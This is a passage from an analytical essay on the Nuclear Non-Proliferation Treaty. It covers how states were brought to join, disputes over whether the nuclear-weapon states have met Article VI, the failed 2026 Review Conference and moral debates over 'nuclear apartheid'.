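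She then distinguishes four tools that Washington used: low-cost diplomacy (ordinary requests), high-cost diplomacy (which includes personal appeals from the president), positive inducements (material rewards), and coercion (threatening or using sanctions or force). She expects highly embedded states to join quickly after low-cost diplomacy, and moderately or weakly embedded states to take longer and need personal appeals or rewards. She expects antagonistic states to face coercion, which often fails.

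Gibbons examined eleven cases: Japan, Indonesia and Egypt in each of three periods, Cuba in the first period and South Africa in the second. Sauer, writing in Craig and colleagues, counts seven cases in which American influence worked and three in which it failed. He disputes the remaining case, Cuba, which announced in September 2002 that it would ratify.

Four months before that announcement, the American official John Bolton had accused Cuba of having biological weapons, and the United States was threatening Iraq over similar accusations. Gibbons believes that Cuba joined out of fear. Sauer sees no clear evidence for this, and points out that Cuba had energy problems and was exploring nuclear power. Gibbons answers that governments rarely admit to giving in to an adversary. She adds that Cuba accepted stricter inspections than it had to and held civil defence drills soon afterwards. Her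 explanation is plausible, but the evidence is too indirect to rule out Sauer's.

Miller also questions Gibbons's claim that coercion was rare. He finds a good deal of it in her own chapters, including the threat to Japan's nuclear supplies and American threats to Egypt and South Africa. Even a polite call from the White House may worry a government that depends on American goodwill. Gibbons largely concedes this. She now thinks it would be more accurate to say that Washington coerced its friends in private and reserved public coercion for states that were weakly embedded or hostile.

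This concession matters when judging whether states believed the treaty was legitimate. If friendly governments joined partly because they feared the consequences of refusing, their signatures are poor evidence that they thought the division into two classes was right. Many may have disliked the inequality but signed to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

Gibbons worked mainly from American documents, and Michal Onderco, another reviewer, says her book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, often lacks the perspective of the countries under pressure. He adds that European governments did a lot of the persuading. The Arms Control Association's reviewer finds it "jarring" to see a global regime as a product of American influence, given how many states complain about the treaty. Gibbons doesn't claim that pressure was the only reason states accepted the treaty. She says most states benefit from it and support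 it because it gives them some confidence that others aren't building bombs.

If American influence did bring many states in, the treaty may depend on that influence lasting. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American policy has helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow since 1945 but is becoming less effective. Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable Institution under Fire?*, worry that the treaty will be harder to enforce and adapt in a world with several great powers.

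### Early and late joiners

Sweden ratified in January 1970, before the treaty came into force. It was neutral, and its military planners had wanted a bomb. Coe and Vaynman can explain this as the choice of a state that preferred general renunciation to an arms race. Sweden is harder to explain with Gibbons's scheme, because it was less closely tied to Washington than West Germany or Japan but joined years before either.

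**West Germany** signed in November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified in May 1975. Both superpowers wanted its signature, as the collusion model predicts. Persuading it was slow and difficult, although on Gibbons's account it should have been quick and easy because West Germany was a highly embedded state. Part of the delay had little to do with reluctance, since the members of Euratom first had to settle their inspection arrangements with the IAEA. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified on the same day as West Germany. Brandt's role suggests that a change of government could matter as much as foreign pressure.

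Japan signed in February 1970 but didn't ratify until June 1976. Gibbons treats it as a model of a highly embedded state, so the six-year wait needs explaining. She blames President Nixon, who cared little about the treaty, and thinks Japan might have joined sooner if he and Henry Kissinger had shown more direct interest. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a quick accession could be credited to American persuasion and a slow one blamed on too little American effort.

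South Africa comes closest to Coe and Vaynman's idea of a spoiler. In August 1977 the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert and told the United States. American satellites confirmed the finding, and Western governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the site. The two superpowers had worked together against a state that was unfriendly to Moscow but still useful to Washington. They stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs. It joined the treaty in 1991, after deciding for itself to give them up.

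Argentina and Brazil fit neither theory well. Both were on reasonable terms with Washington for much of the period, and neither built a bomb. Yet they stayed out of the treaty for more than two decades, partly because they considered it discriminatory. They joined after both had ended military rule and opened their nuclear sites to each other. Their decisions to join seem hard to explain without domestic politics and fairness, though Gibbons gives little weight to either.

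The collusion model better explains why the superpowers pressed particular states, while Gibbons better explains how they did it. Neither predicts very well when states joined the treaty. Governments that wanted concessions had a reason to wait even when they had no intention of building a bomb, and a theory that sorts states by their interest in the bomb or their friendship with Washington will tend to miss this.

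### Did joining hold anyone back?

This makes the treaty's own effect hard to measure. Suppose that 150 states have no interest in the bomb, 20 are determined to pursue it, and the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If 140 of the uninterested states and 10 of the determined ones join, 10 of the 150 members will pursue a bomb, or about 7 percent. Among the 20 states outside the treaty, 10 will, or 50 percent. Membership would then appear to cut the risk by almost nine-tenths, even though the treaty has no effect in this example.

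Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used states' commitments to other treaties to estimate how inclined each government was to join agreements like the NPT. They then compared members with non-members that had similar inclinations, rather than comparing, say, Sweden with Pakistan. Even with this correction, they found that states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Gibbons and Herzog cite the result as evidence that joining the treaty has a causal effect.

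This is better evidence than the gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's count, but it still depends on how well a government's treaty record reveals its intentions. Two governments that signed much the same agreements on trade or human rights may have different plans for a bomb. If a government privately decides to abandon its nuclear programme and then joins the treaty to reassure its neighbours, that decision explains both why it signed and why it did not build a bomb. The treaty may still have helped by making the decision visible and harder to reverse, but a statistical comparison would overstate its effect.

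Critics like Sauer are not convinced that the treaty has succeeded, and he and Joelien Pretorius have argued that states should consider leaving it. Gibbons replies that Sauer overlooks an established body of research. Miller goes further and writes that "quantitative study after quantitative study" has shown that the treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the kind of states that join. Coe and Vaynman read the earlier research differently. In 2015 they concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, and they presented this as contrary to the findings of previous studies.

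The disagreement may arise partly because these studies compare members with outsiders. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers also restrained states that had never joined, as when they stopped South Africa's test in 1977. This restraint makes outsiders look more like members, so the comparison will understate what the wider regime achieved. It can therefore overstate the effect of signing and understate the effect of the pressure behind it.

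## Have the five kept their side of the bargain?

Nearly all the non-nuclear-weapon states have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It is harder to say whether the five nuclear-weapon states have kept theirs, partly because lawyers disagree about what the five promised.

### The wording of Article VI

Article VI requires the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament, and also on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces too (quoted in Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). The phrase "at an early date" is the closest the article comes to a deadline, and it applies only to the arms race.

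The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the article its most demanding reading. In its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the judges unanimously found an obligation to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They called it a duty to achieve a precise result. On that view, even decades of sincere talks would not be enough if they produced no result.

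Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, rejected this reading in *Debating Disarmament* (2007). He argued that the parties had promised only to pursue negotiations, and Article VI does not contain the words "bring to a conclusion". The drafting history also supports him, since the two chairmen refused to include a list of disarmament measures. The General Assembly had asked the court about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, not about Article VI, and advisory opinions do not bind states.

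Ford's reading of the text seems stronger, but a duty to negotiate is still binding. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the same court held that states under such a duty must negotiate meaningfully, which a state fails to do if it insists on its own position without considering any change. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore breach Article VI by refusing to talk, or by talking with no intention of changing its position.

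There is also a dispute over whether the other members' restraint depends on disarmament at all. Karim Haggag of SIPRI describes a "grand bargain" in which other states go without nuclear weapons if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. Ford denied that there was any such condition, and Article II, which contains the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, doesn't mention one.

Under the general law of treaties, if one party commits a serious breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A single party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. A government might argue that the five's failure to disarm has done this, but it would have to explain why it stayed in the treaty for decades while the failure was obvious, so withdrawing under Article X would be simpler.

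### The Marshall Islands go to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to get a ruling by filing cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states.

Six of the nine cases did not proceed because the court can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. The United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea had neither accepted it in advance nor agreed to take part. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance, so Britain was the only nuclear-weapon state under the NPT that had to respond in court. The Marshall Islands relied on Article VI against Britain, and argued that customary international law put the same duty on India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty.

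In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether any state had broken a duty to disarm. It can rule only on an existing dispute, and the majority held that none existed when the Marshall Islands filed. A dispute existed only if the other state knew, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands opposed its position.

The Marshall Islands pointed to a speech its delegate had made at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, two months before filing, in which he said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority found this too general, and Britain had not attended the conference. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, so the president's casting vote decided it. The votes in the other two cases were nine to seven. The judges from the five nuclear-weapon states all voted for dismissal.

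The dissenting judges thought the majority had been too formal, since the two sides plainly disagreed by the time they argued in court. In principle, the Marshall Islands could have sent Britain a letter of complaint, waited for a reply and filed again. Britain ruled this out in February 2017 by no longer accepting the court's jurisdiction over nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to be parties.

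The Marshall Islands had also sued the United States in an American federal court. An appeals court rejected that case in 2017, holding that American judges could not enforce Article VI. No court has decided whether a nuclear-weapon state has complied with the article.

### What the five promised in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The other members had more leverage in 1995 than at any time since. The treaty's initial term was ending, and a majority of the parties could choose to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period or for a series of fixed periods. Some non-aligned states, led by Indonesia, wanted successive 25-year periods, which would have given them a chance at each renewal to ask what the five had done about disarmament.

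The five and their allies wanted an indefinite extension, and more than half the parties backed a Canadian proposal for one. To avoid a divisive vote, the conference combined the extension with other decisions. The parties agreed to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, to start talks at once on ending production of bomb material, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. They also adopted a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which had helped win over the Arab states.

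These promises had no expiry date either, but the treaty would stay in force even if the five failed to keep them. The non-nuclear-weapon states had given up their one scheduled chance to refuse to renew it.

The value of that chance is debatable. Many non-nuclear-weapon states had joined the treaty to restrain their neighbours, and letting it lapse would have hurt them by releasing those neighbours from their promises too. A series of fixed periods might still have been useful, because a government can bargain over the terms of a renewal without wanting the treaty to end. Since 1995, members have had cruder tools. They can withdraw, refuse additional inspections or withhold consensus at a Review Conference, where each of the five can withhold it too.

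In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, though without a date. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, credit the New Agenda Coalition, a small group of states, with much of the mediation on disarmament that year. The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan and is still the last to have agreed on a substantive final document.

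| Commitment | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | Opened for signature in 1996 but still not in force |
| Negotiate an end to the production of bomb material | 1995, repeated in 2000 and 2010 | No treaty |
| Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Bring the START II arms reduction treaty into force | 2000 | Never came into force |
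| Hold a conference on a Middle East zone by 2012 | 2010 | Did not meet as planned |
| Bring the New START treaty into force | 2010 | In force from 2011, expired in 2026 |

The record is poor, though there has been some progress. States finished negotiating the test ban on time, and most of the nuclear-armed states have stopped testing. But nine more states must ratify the ban before it can take effect, and Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that these include the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

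The conference documents are usually treated as political promises, not as additions to the treaty. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore abandon one without formally breaching the NPT, as the United States did with several of the thirteen steps under George W. Bush. Potter and Bidgood also blame the other members for letting the promises lapse. They found that most states at a 2025 preparatory meeting were reluctant to dwell on past obligations and that many non-nuclear-weapon states deferred to the five.

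### Fewer warheads, but more of them usable

The five's best evidence of good faith is the fall in the number of warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 the total was 12,187, about 83 percent lower.

The peak came sixteen years after the treaty entered into force, however, so the arms race hardly ended "at an early date". Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to some of the cuts by treaty, and both have cited those agreements as compliance with Article VI. But the end of their rivalry probably explains more of the fall than the NPT does.

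The total also conceals a change of direction. It consists of usable warheads, $S$, and retired ones waiting for dismantling, $R$:

$$T = S + R$$

Dismantling a retired warhead reduces the total number of warheads but not the number available for use in a war. In January 2026, the usable stockpile was about 9,745 warheads, and about 2,440 more were retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the usable stockpile had grown by roughly 130 in a year, even though the total had fallen. This was the ninth increase in nine years, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

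About 4,012 warheads were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces, around 100 more than in January 2025. Part of that increase may reflect Kristensen and Korda's revised estimate of Russian deployments rather than real growth. They think new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than Russia and the United States dismantle old ones, which would cause the world total to start rising.

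The five hold about 96 percent of all warheads. The table combines Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for January 2026 with the plans and forecasts that SIPRI reports.

| State | All warheads | Usable | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | Deployments likely to rise as new missiles carry more warheads |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | Deployments likely to rise |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing faster than any other arsenal, perhaps past 1,000 by 2030 |
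| France | 370 | 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Government raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021 |

Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, which would have been a clear example of disarmament, but Kristensen and colleagues think the cut never happened. Britain and France have also stopped publishing the size of their arsenals, so other treaty members will find it harder to check what they do next.

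### No limits since February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both sides said they were still observing the limits.

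When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, argued that a treaty with Russia alone was out of date. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), he pointed to China's build-up and Russia's tactical weapons, which New START had not covered.

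China refuses to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. At the 2026 Review Conference, its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, accused the United States of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. Russia says that if the talks include China, they should include Britain and France. Each position is defensible, but together they give every government a reason to wait for another. In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement had not begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

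On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

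Xi's published remarks gave one faint sign of movement. They left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that a country needed only about ten nuclear weapons but that deep cuts were "a hard thing" for him.

Kimball concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. This is hard to dispute under the court's reading of the article. Under Ford's narrower reading, a government could answer that it has offered to talk and cannot negotiate alone. Washington proposed talks among all five, and Moscow offered to extend the limits. But if each government makes only offers it knows the others will refuse, those offers are weak evidence of good faith. At the end of November 2026, none of the five was negotiating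 limits on its arsenal with another.

### Help with peaceful nuclear technology

The five and other advanced nuclear states have done better on their promise to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully, though the results are modest. Much of the organized aid comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which trains specialists and supplies equipment. Some of the aid concerns power stations, but the agency also helps hospitals offer radiotherapy, farmers breed hardier crops, and governments control insect pests by releasing sterilized males.

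In the early 2020s the programme supported roughly a thousand projects in about 150 countries and territories. Its main fund had an annual target of around €90 million, or about €600,000 per country, which is less than a single modern radiotherapy machine can cost. Donors also fund particular projects, including through the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which the United States launched in 2010.

Developing countries have long complained that the fund depends on voluntary contributions, while the IAEA's compulsory budget pays for safeguards. This makes the agency's funding for inspecting them more reliable than its funding for helping them. The aid is also a poor reward for joining the NPT because it is open to all IAEA members, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which have taken part in the programme without joining the treaty.

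Large transfers of nuclear technology are mostly commercial. Russia is building Bangladesh's first nuclear power station, at Rooppur, and lent Bangladesh about $11.4 billion towards the cost. That loan is more than the IAEA fund would spend in a century at its recent rate. Bangladesh's NPT membership made the deal easier, but Russia had its own reasons to want the sale.

Article V of the treaty promised cheap peaceful nuclear explosions, but that promise was never fulfilled. Engineers lost interest because of the fallout and the cost, and the 1996 test ban would forbid such explosions anyway.

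Export rules have narrowed the more important promise in Article IV. India built its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates their rules for selling nuclear material and equipment. In 1978 they published guidelines calling for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs. In 1992 they agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and in 2011 they tightened the conditions for enrichment and reprocessing sales.

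The technical case for caution is strong. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need around 4 percent, and bombs about 90 percent. This makes reactor fuel sound far from bomb material, but most of the effort goes into the early stages, when the plant has to process a great deal of unwanted uranium. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units (SWU). If the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, producing one kilogram at 90 percent takes

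$$143 + 50 = 193 \text{ SWU}$$

The first 143 units bring the uranium to 4 percent, and the other 50 bring it to weapons grade. A country that enriches uranium for ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

States disagree about whether Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium. The article affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" but does not mention enrichment. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons. The United States has tried to stop the technology from spreading further, and in 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear cooperation. Iran's claim to the same right has been central to its long dispute with Washington. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, observes that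 peaceful use can unite the members as a shared benefit but divides them when they argue about it in terms of rights.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its own case in 2008, when it exempted India from the rule that buyers must place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. It gained the nuclear trade for which treaty members had accepted full inspections, without having to accept full inspections itself.

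### The 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026 gave the five a chance to restate their promises. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page first draft early to leave time for bargaining. The last version was eight pages long.

The disarmament section lost the most. The early text had stressed urgency, criticized the expansion and modernization of arsenals, and called for a successor to New START. It had also addressed a halt to producing bomb material and no first use (a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict). According to the United Nations, all these passages were weaker or gone by the final draft.

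Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove the more specific commitments, even while they criticized one another over arsenals and testing. This left a call for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". All five had undertaken to negotiate when they joined the treaty, but in 2026 they would agree only to this weaker language.

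The five also resisted closer questioning. Earlier drafts would have required each nuclear-weapon state to present a report on its record and discuss it with the other members in every five-year review cycle. Elbahtimy (2026), who attended the conference, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organizations.

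The other members did win one argument, over the test ban. The United States tried to remove support for the ban, but most states insisted on keeping it, and the final draft still stressed that the nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the ban.

The conference finally broke down over Iran, not disarmament. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. An early draft had noted "grave concerns" about the attacks, as Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) records, but Viet had removed this after the United States objected.

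On 22 May, with the Iran paragraph still not agreed, Viet decided not to put the document to the conference. He could have forced one side to block it publicly but said he wanted to remain neutral. The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed it, and it also failed.

Regional disputes had also prevented agreement at the two previous conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over plans for a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 because the text referred to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Disarmament was therefore not the stated cause of any of the three failures. Elbahtimy thinks this is misleading, because the public clashes in 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment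 with weak drafts. He writes that in 2026 even many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the document passed.

### Is the treaty decaying?

Elbahtimy believes that three failed conferences in a row are more than a temporary setback. No earlier run of failures had lasted that long. He calls it "self-soothing" to argue that the treaty works perfectly well without agreed documents, because he thinks a treaty's strength depends on its members continuing to accept it and invest in it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also describes more than a temporary setback, and predicts that many members will conclude that the five now care about little in the treaty except stopping others from getting the bomb.

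NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) is less pessimistic. It compares the Review Conferences with the UN's annual climate summits, which often end in weak agreements but keep governments talking and exchanging information. It also warns that the treaty could decline because its members come to believe it is declining. Chatham House itself calls the treaty's record of preventing proliferation "impressive".

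Before the conference met, Potter and Bidgood raised a more basic objection. They doubted that a consensus document is a good measure of success, because states so often ignore what they have agreed to. The treaty's history supports them. Only the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final declaration reviewing the treaty. Membership kept growing despite the failures, and after the successes of 2000 and 2010 the five still neglected much of what they had promised.

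The 1985 conference shows that states can reach agreement even when international tensions are high. The two superpowers' arsenals were close to their peak, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union put their quarrels aside at the conference because both wanted to protect the treaty. In 2026, the nuclear-weapon states cooperated mainly to reduce what the conference document would require of them.

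The text of the final draft is a more worrying sign than the failure to adopt it, because it would have committed the five to less than Article VI already required of them. The collapse over Iran might have been bad luck in a year of war, and a calmer year might produce an agreed document. But the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the draft. If Iran had accepted it too, the conference might have been seen as a success.

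## Is it unjust to give some states a lasting privilege?

The five nuclear-weapon states have a poor record on disarmament, but that is a moral objection to the treaty only if their privilege depended on disarming. Some defenders of the treaty think it did. Others think an unequal rule is justified as long as it keeps the world safer.

The argument conflates several questions. Lee (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement*, separates three: whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world more dangerous, whether a state without them may acquire them, and what other states may do to stop it. Even if a government were wrong to build a bomb, its enemies might also be wrong to attack its reactors. Judging the NPT also means asking whether states that already have nuclear weapons may keep them.

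### Nye's defence of inequality

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended unequal status in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". In a 2005 column for the Taipei Times, he argued that impartial people would not always choose equality. If the world's states had debated in 1939 whether the United States should invent the bomb, he wrote, they might have said that everyone should have it or no one should. But if they had known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have approved of Roosevelt building it first.

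Nye thought that countries could accept unequal possession as moral if certain conditions held, and he gave these as examples:

- The weapons serve only self-defence.
- The states that have them take special steps to make their use less likely.
- The weapons help to preserve the independence of all states and do not serve imperial expansion.
- Arsenals shrink as political conditions permit.

In 2005 he judged that the NPT came close to meeting them. He didn't think Article VI could require prompt disarmament unless that would make the world more stable, because undemocratic states might cheat. But he expected the five nuclear-weapon states to keep reducing the role of their weapons and to avoid new programmes that suggested they might use them.

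Nye's case for stopping more states from getting nuclear weapons is that a government that builds a bomb exposes other countries to accidents, theft by terrorists and a regional arms race, risks they never agreed to. Its sovereignty therefore doesn't settle whether it may build one. Nye (2025), in *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, called the alternative "anarchic equality" and thought most states found it more dangerous than some inequality in weapons.

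Nye (2023) wrote in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that Russia had seized territory in Ukraine and used nuclear threats to deter a Western response. Those actions are hard to reconcile with his conditions about self-defence and the independence of all states. Yet he concluded that the war was a reason to reinforce the NPT. He did not suggest that Russia should lose its status, which the treaty has no procedure for removing, or that other states were now free to acquire nuclear weapons. His conditions therefore set obligations for the five recognized states but do little to limit the ban on newcomers. For Nye, that ban rests on the danger of further spread, which remains even when one of the five behaves badly.

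The condition about shrinking arsenals is connected to a simple calculation. Nye quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who imagined a 1 percent chance of nuclear war this year and a chance each later year that is only 80 percent of the year before. The total for all time is then about 5 percent:

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.8} = 0.05$$

If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of a war within a century would be about 63 percent, and it would keep rising after that. Nye warns that the risk in one year is not independent of earlier years, since leaders learn from crises, as they did from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even so, anyone who defends the five states' privilege by its consequences needs the annual risk to keep falling.

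### "Nuclear apartheid"

In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), saying India could hardly accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". He never mentions the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, but a line based only on a date is easy to call arbitrary.

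Singh starts from the principle that all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate. If nuclear weapons make the five safer, he asks, why would India's be dangerous? If deterrence works in the West, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He would accept either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

By "apartheid" he means more than the privilege of the five. He describes a zone from Vancouver to Vladivostok in which nuclear-armed states protect their partners, and the United States also protects Japan, South Korea and Australasia. China has its own weapons. He writes that only Africa and southern Asia remain outside. By his account, Canada and Germany are among the privileged, although the NPT classes both as non-nuclear-weapon states.

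Others have used the phrase more broadly. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) records that the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam complained of a "nuclear apartheid regime" for the world's "nonwhite nations". Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan who presided over the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, saw little hope for non-proliferation under "the rules of nuclear apartheid". An Iranian ambassador applied the phrase to an international fuel bank.

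The comparison with apartheid does not fit the treaty's text well. The treaty does not divide states by race, since China is one of the five and Sweden, Canada and Germany are among the excluded. Governments could also refuse to sign the NPT, as India did, whereas South Africa's white government classified people by race and gave them no say.

The argument behind the slogan is about consistency, and Bass sets it out as a ranking. The best outcome is that nobody has nuclear weapons, the second best is that everybody does, and the worst is that your rivals have them and you don't. He finds this argument weak because one state's wrong doesn't entitle another to commit it, and breaking a rule doesn't abolish it, just as a murder doesn't stop people from valuing life.

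Bass also doubts that exclusion from something so dangerous is always a loss. He expects that if the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962, after keeping the bomb from your country for openly racist reasons, you would feel more relief at being spared than anger at their bigotry. He adds that if the world order is unjust, the remedy is for powerful countries to treat others more fairly, since having a bomb doesn't lift anyone out of poverty.

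Mao was consistent. Soon after testing its own bomb, China proposed to help Indonesia get one. Singh is less consistent. If every nation's security counts equally, Pakistan had as good a claim to a deterrent as India, yet he condemns Chinese help for Pakistan's programme as a flagrant violation of the NPT. He could fairly reply that China had signed the treaty and was breaking its word, but that doesn't explain why Pakistan's security should matter less. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian objected instead that India's tests contradicted its own doctrine that deterrence was "abhorrent". Singh's principle is a stronger argument against the five states' arsenals than for India building its own.

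His argument is stronger than Bass's on one point. Bass notes that most societies let only licensed doctors prescribe morphine, and that nobody has grounds to object if such rules are reasonably aimed at public safety. But anyone who trains can become a doctor, while no state could qualify under the NPT after 1966. A closer comparison would be a law that let only people who were already prescribing morphine on a certain date prescribe it.

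Such a law might still make sense if, as with the bomb, the only way to qualify were to do the harm the law was meant to prevent. This is a good reason to close the list, but it doesn't show that the states on it deserved their places or should keep them indefinitely.

### A stage on the way to disarmament

Most non-aligned states accept the ban on new nuclear powers but object to the five keeping their weapons permanently. According to Singh, soon after India's tests, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement repeated their call for negotiations on a phased programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons within a specified time. On this view, the division of states into two classes is temporary. An essay in Foreign Policy In Focus quotes one version of this idea, that the five hold their weapons as "a temporary trust" that could not be extended to anyone else.

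Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, gives this position a theoretical basis. She argues that international rules can demand different things of different states if there is a principled reason for the difference. In the NPT, she finds that reason in the grand bargain over disarmament. She writes that the end of the inequality "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". The non-nuclear states thought they were joining a plan to transform the world, but many now see a system for managing it in the interests of the nuclear powers. If they are right, the treaty has lost its justification even though its text is unchanged.

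Even if Article VI never promised that the five states' privileged status would be temporary, a moral claim can rest on expectations that one side knowingly encourages. The five undertook in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals, and after that they could hardly complain that other states had misread the treaty. This argument is weaker for 1968, when the Soviet Union and the United States had just refused to write elimination into the binding text.

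### Who can be trusted with the bomb?

In his 1999 essay "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination", the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson disputes the reasons Western commentators give for keeping nuclear weapons from poorer countries: that these countries cannot afford them, that deterrence among them would be unstable, and that they lack the technical skill or political maturity to handle a bomb. He points to similar failings in the established nuclear powers. Shampa Biswas argues in *Nuclear Desire* (2014) that alarm about states that want the bomb makes the arsenals of those that have it seem normal.

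Some claims about risk do not depend on prejudice. Nye says regions differ in how many civil wars and overthrown governments they have had, and in how firmly civilians control the army. Anyone can check these differences, and they bear on how safe a weapon would be. They also change over time, so they can't justify a permanent list of nuclear-weapon states.

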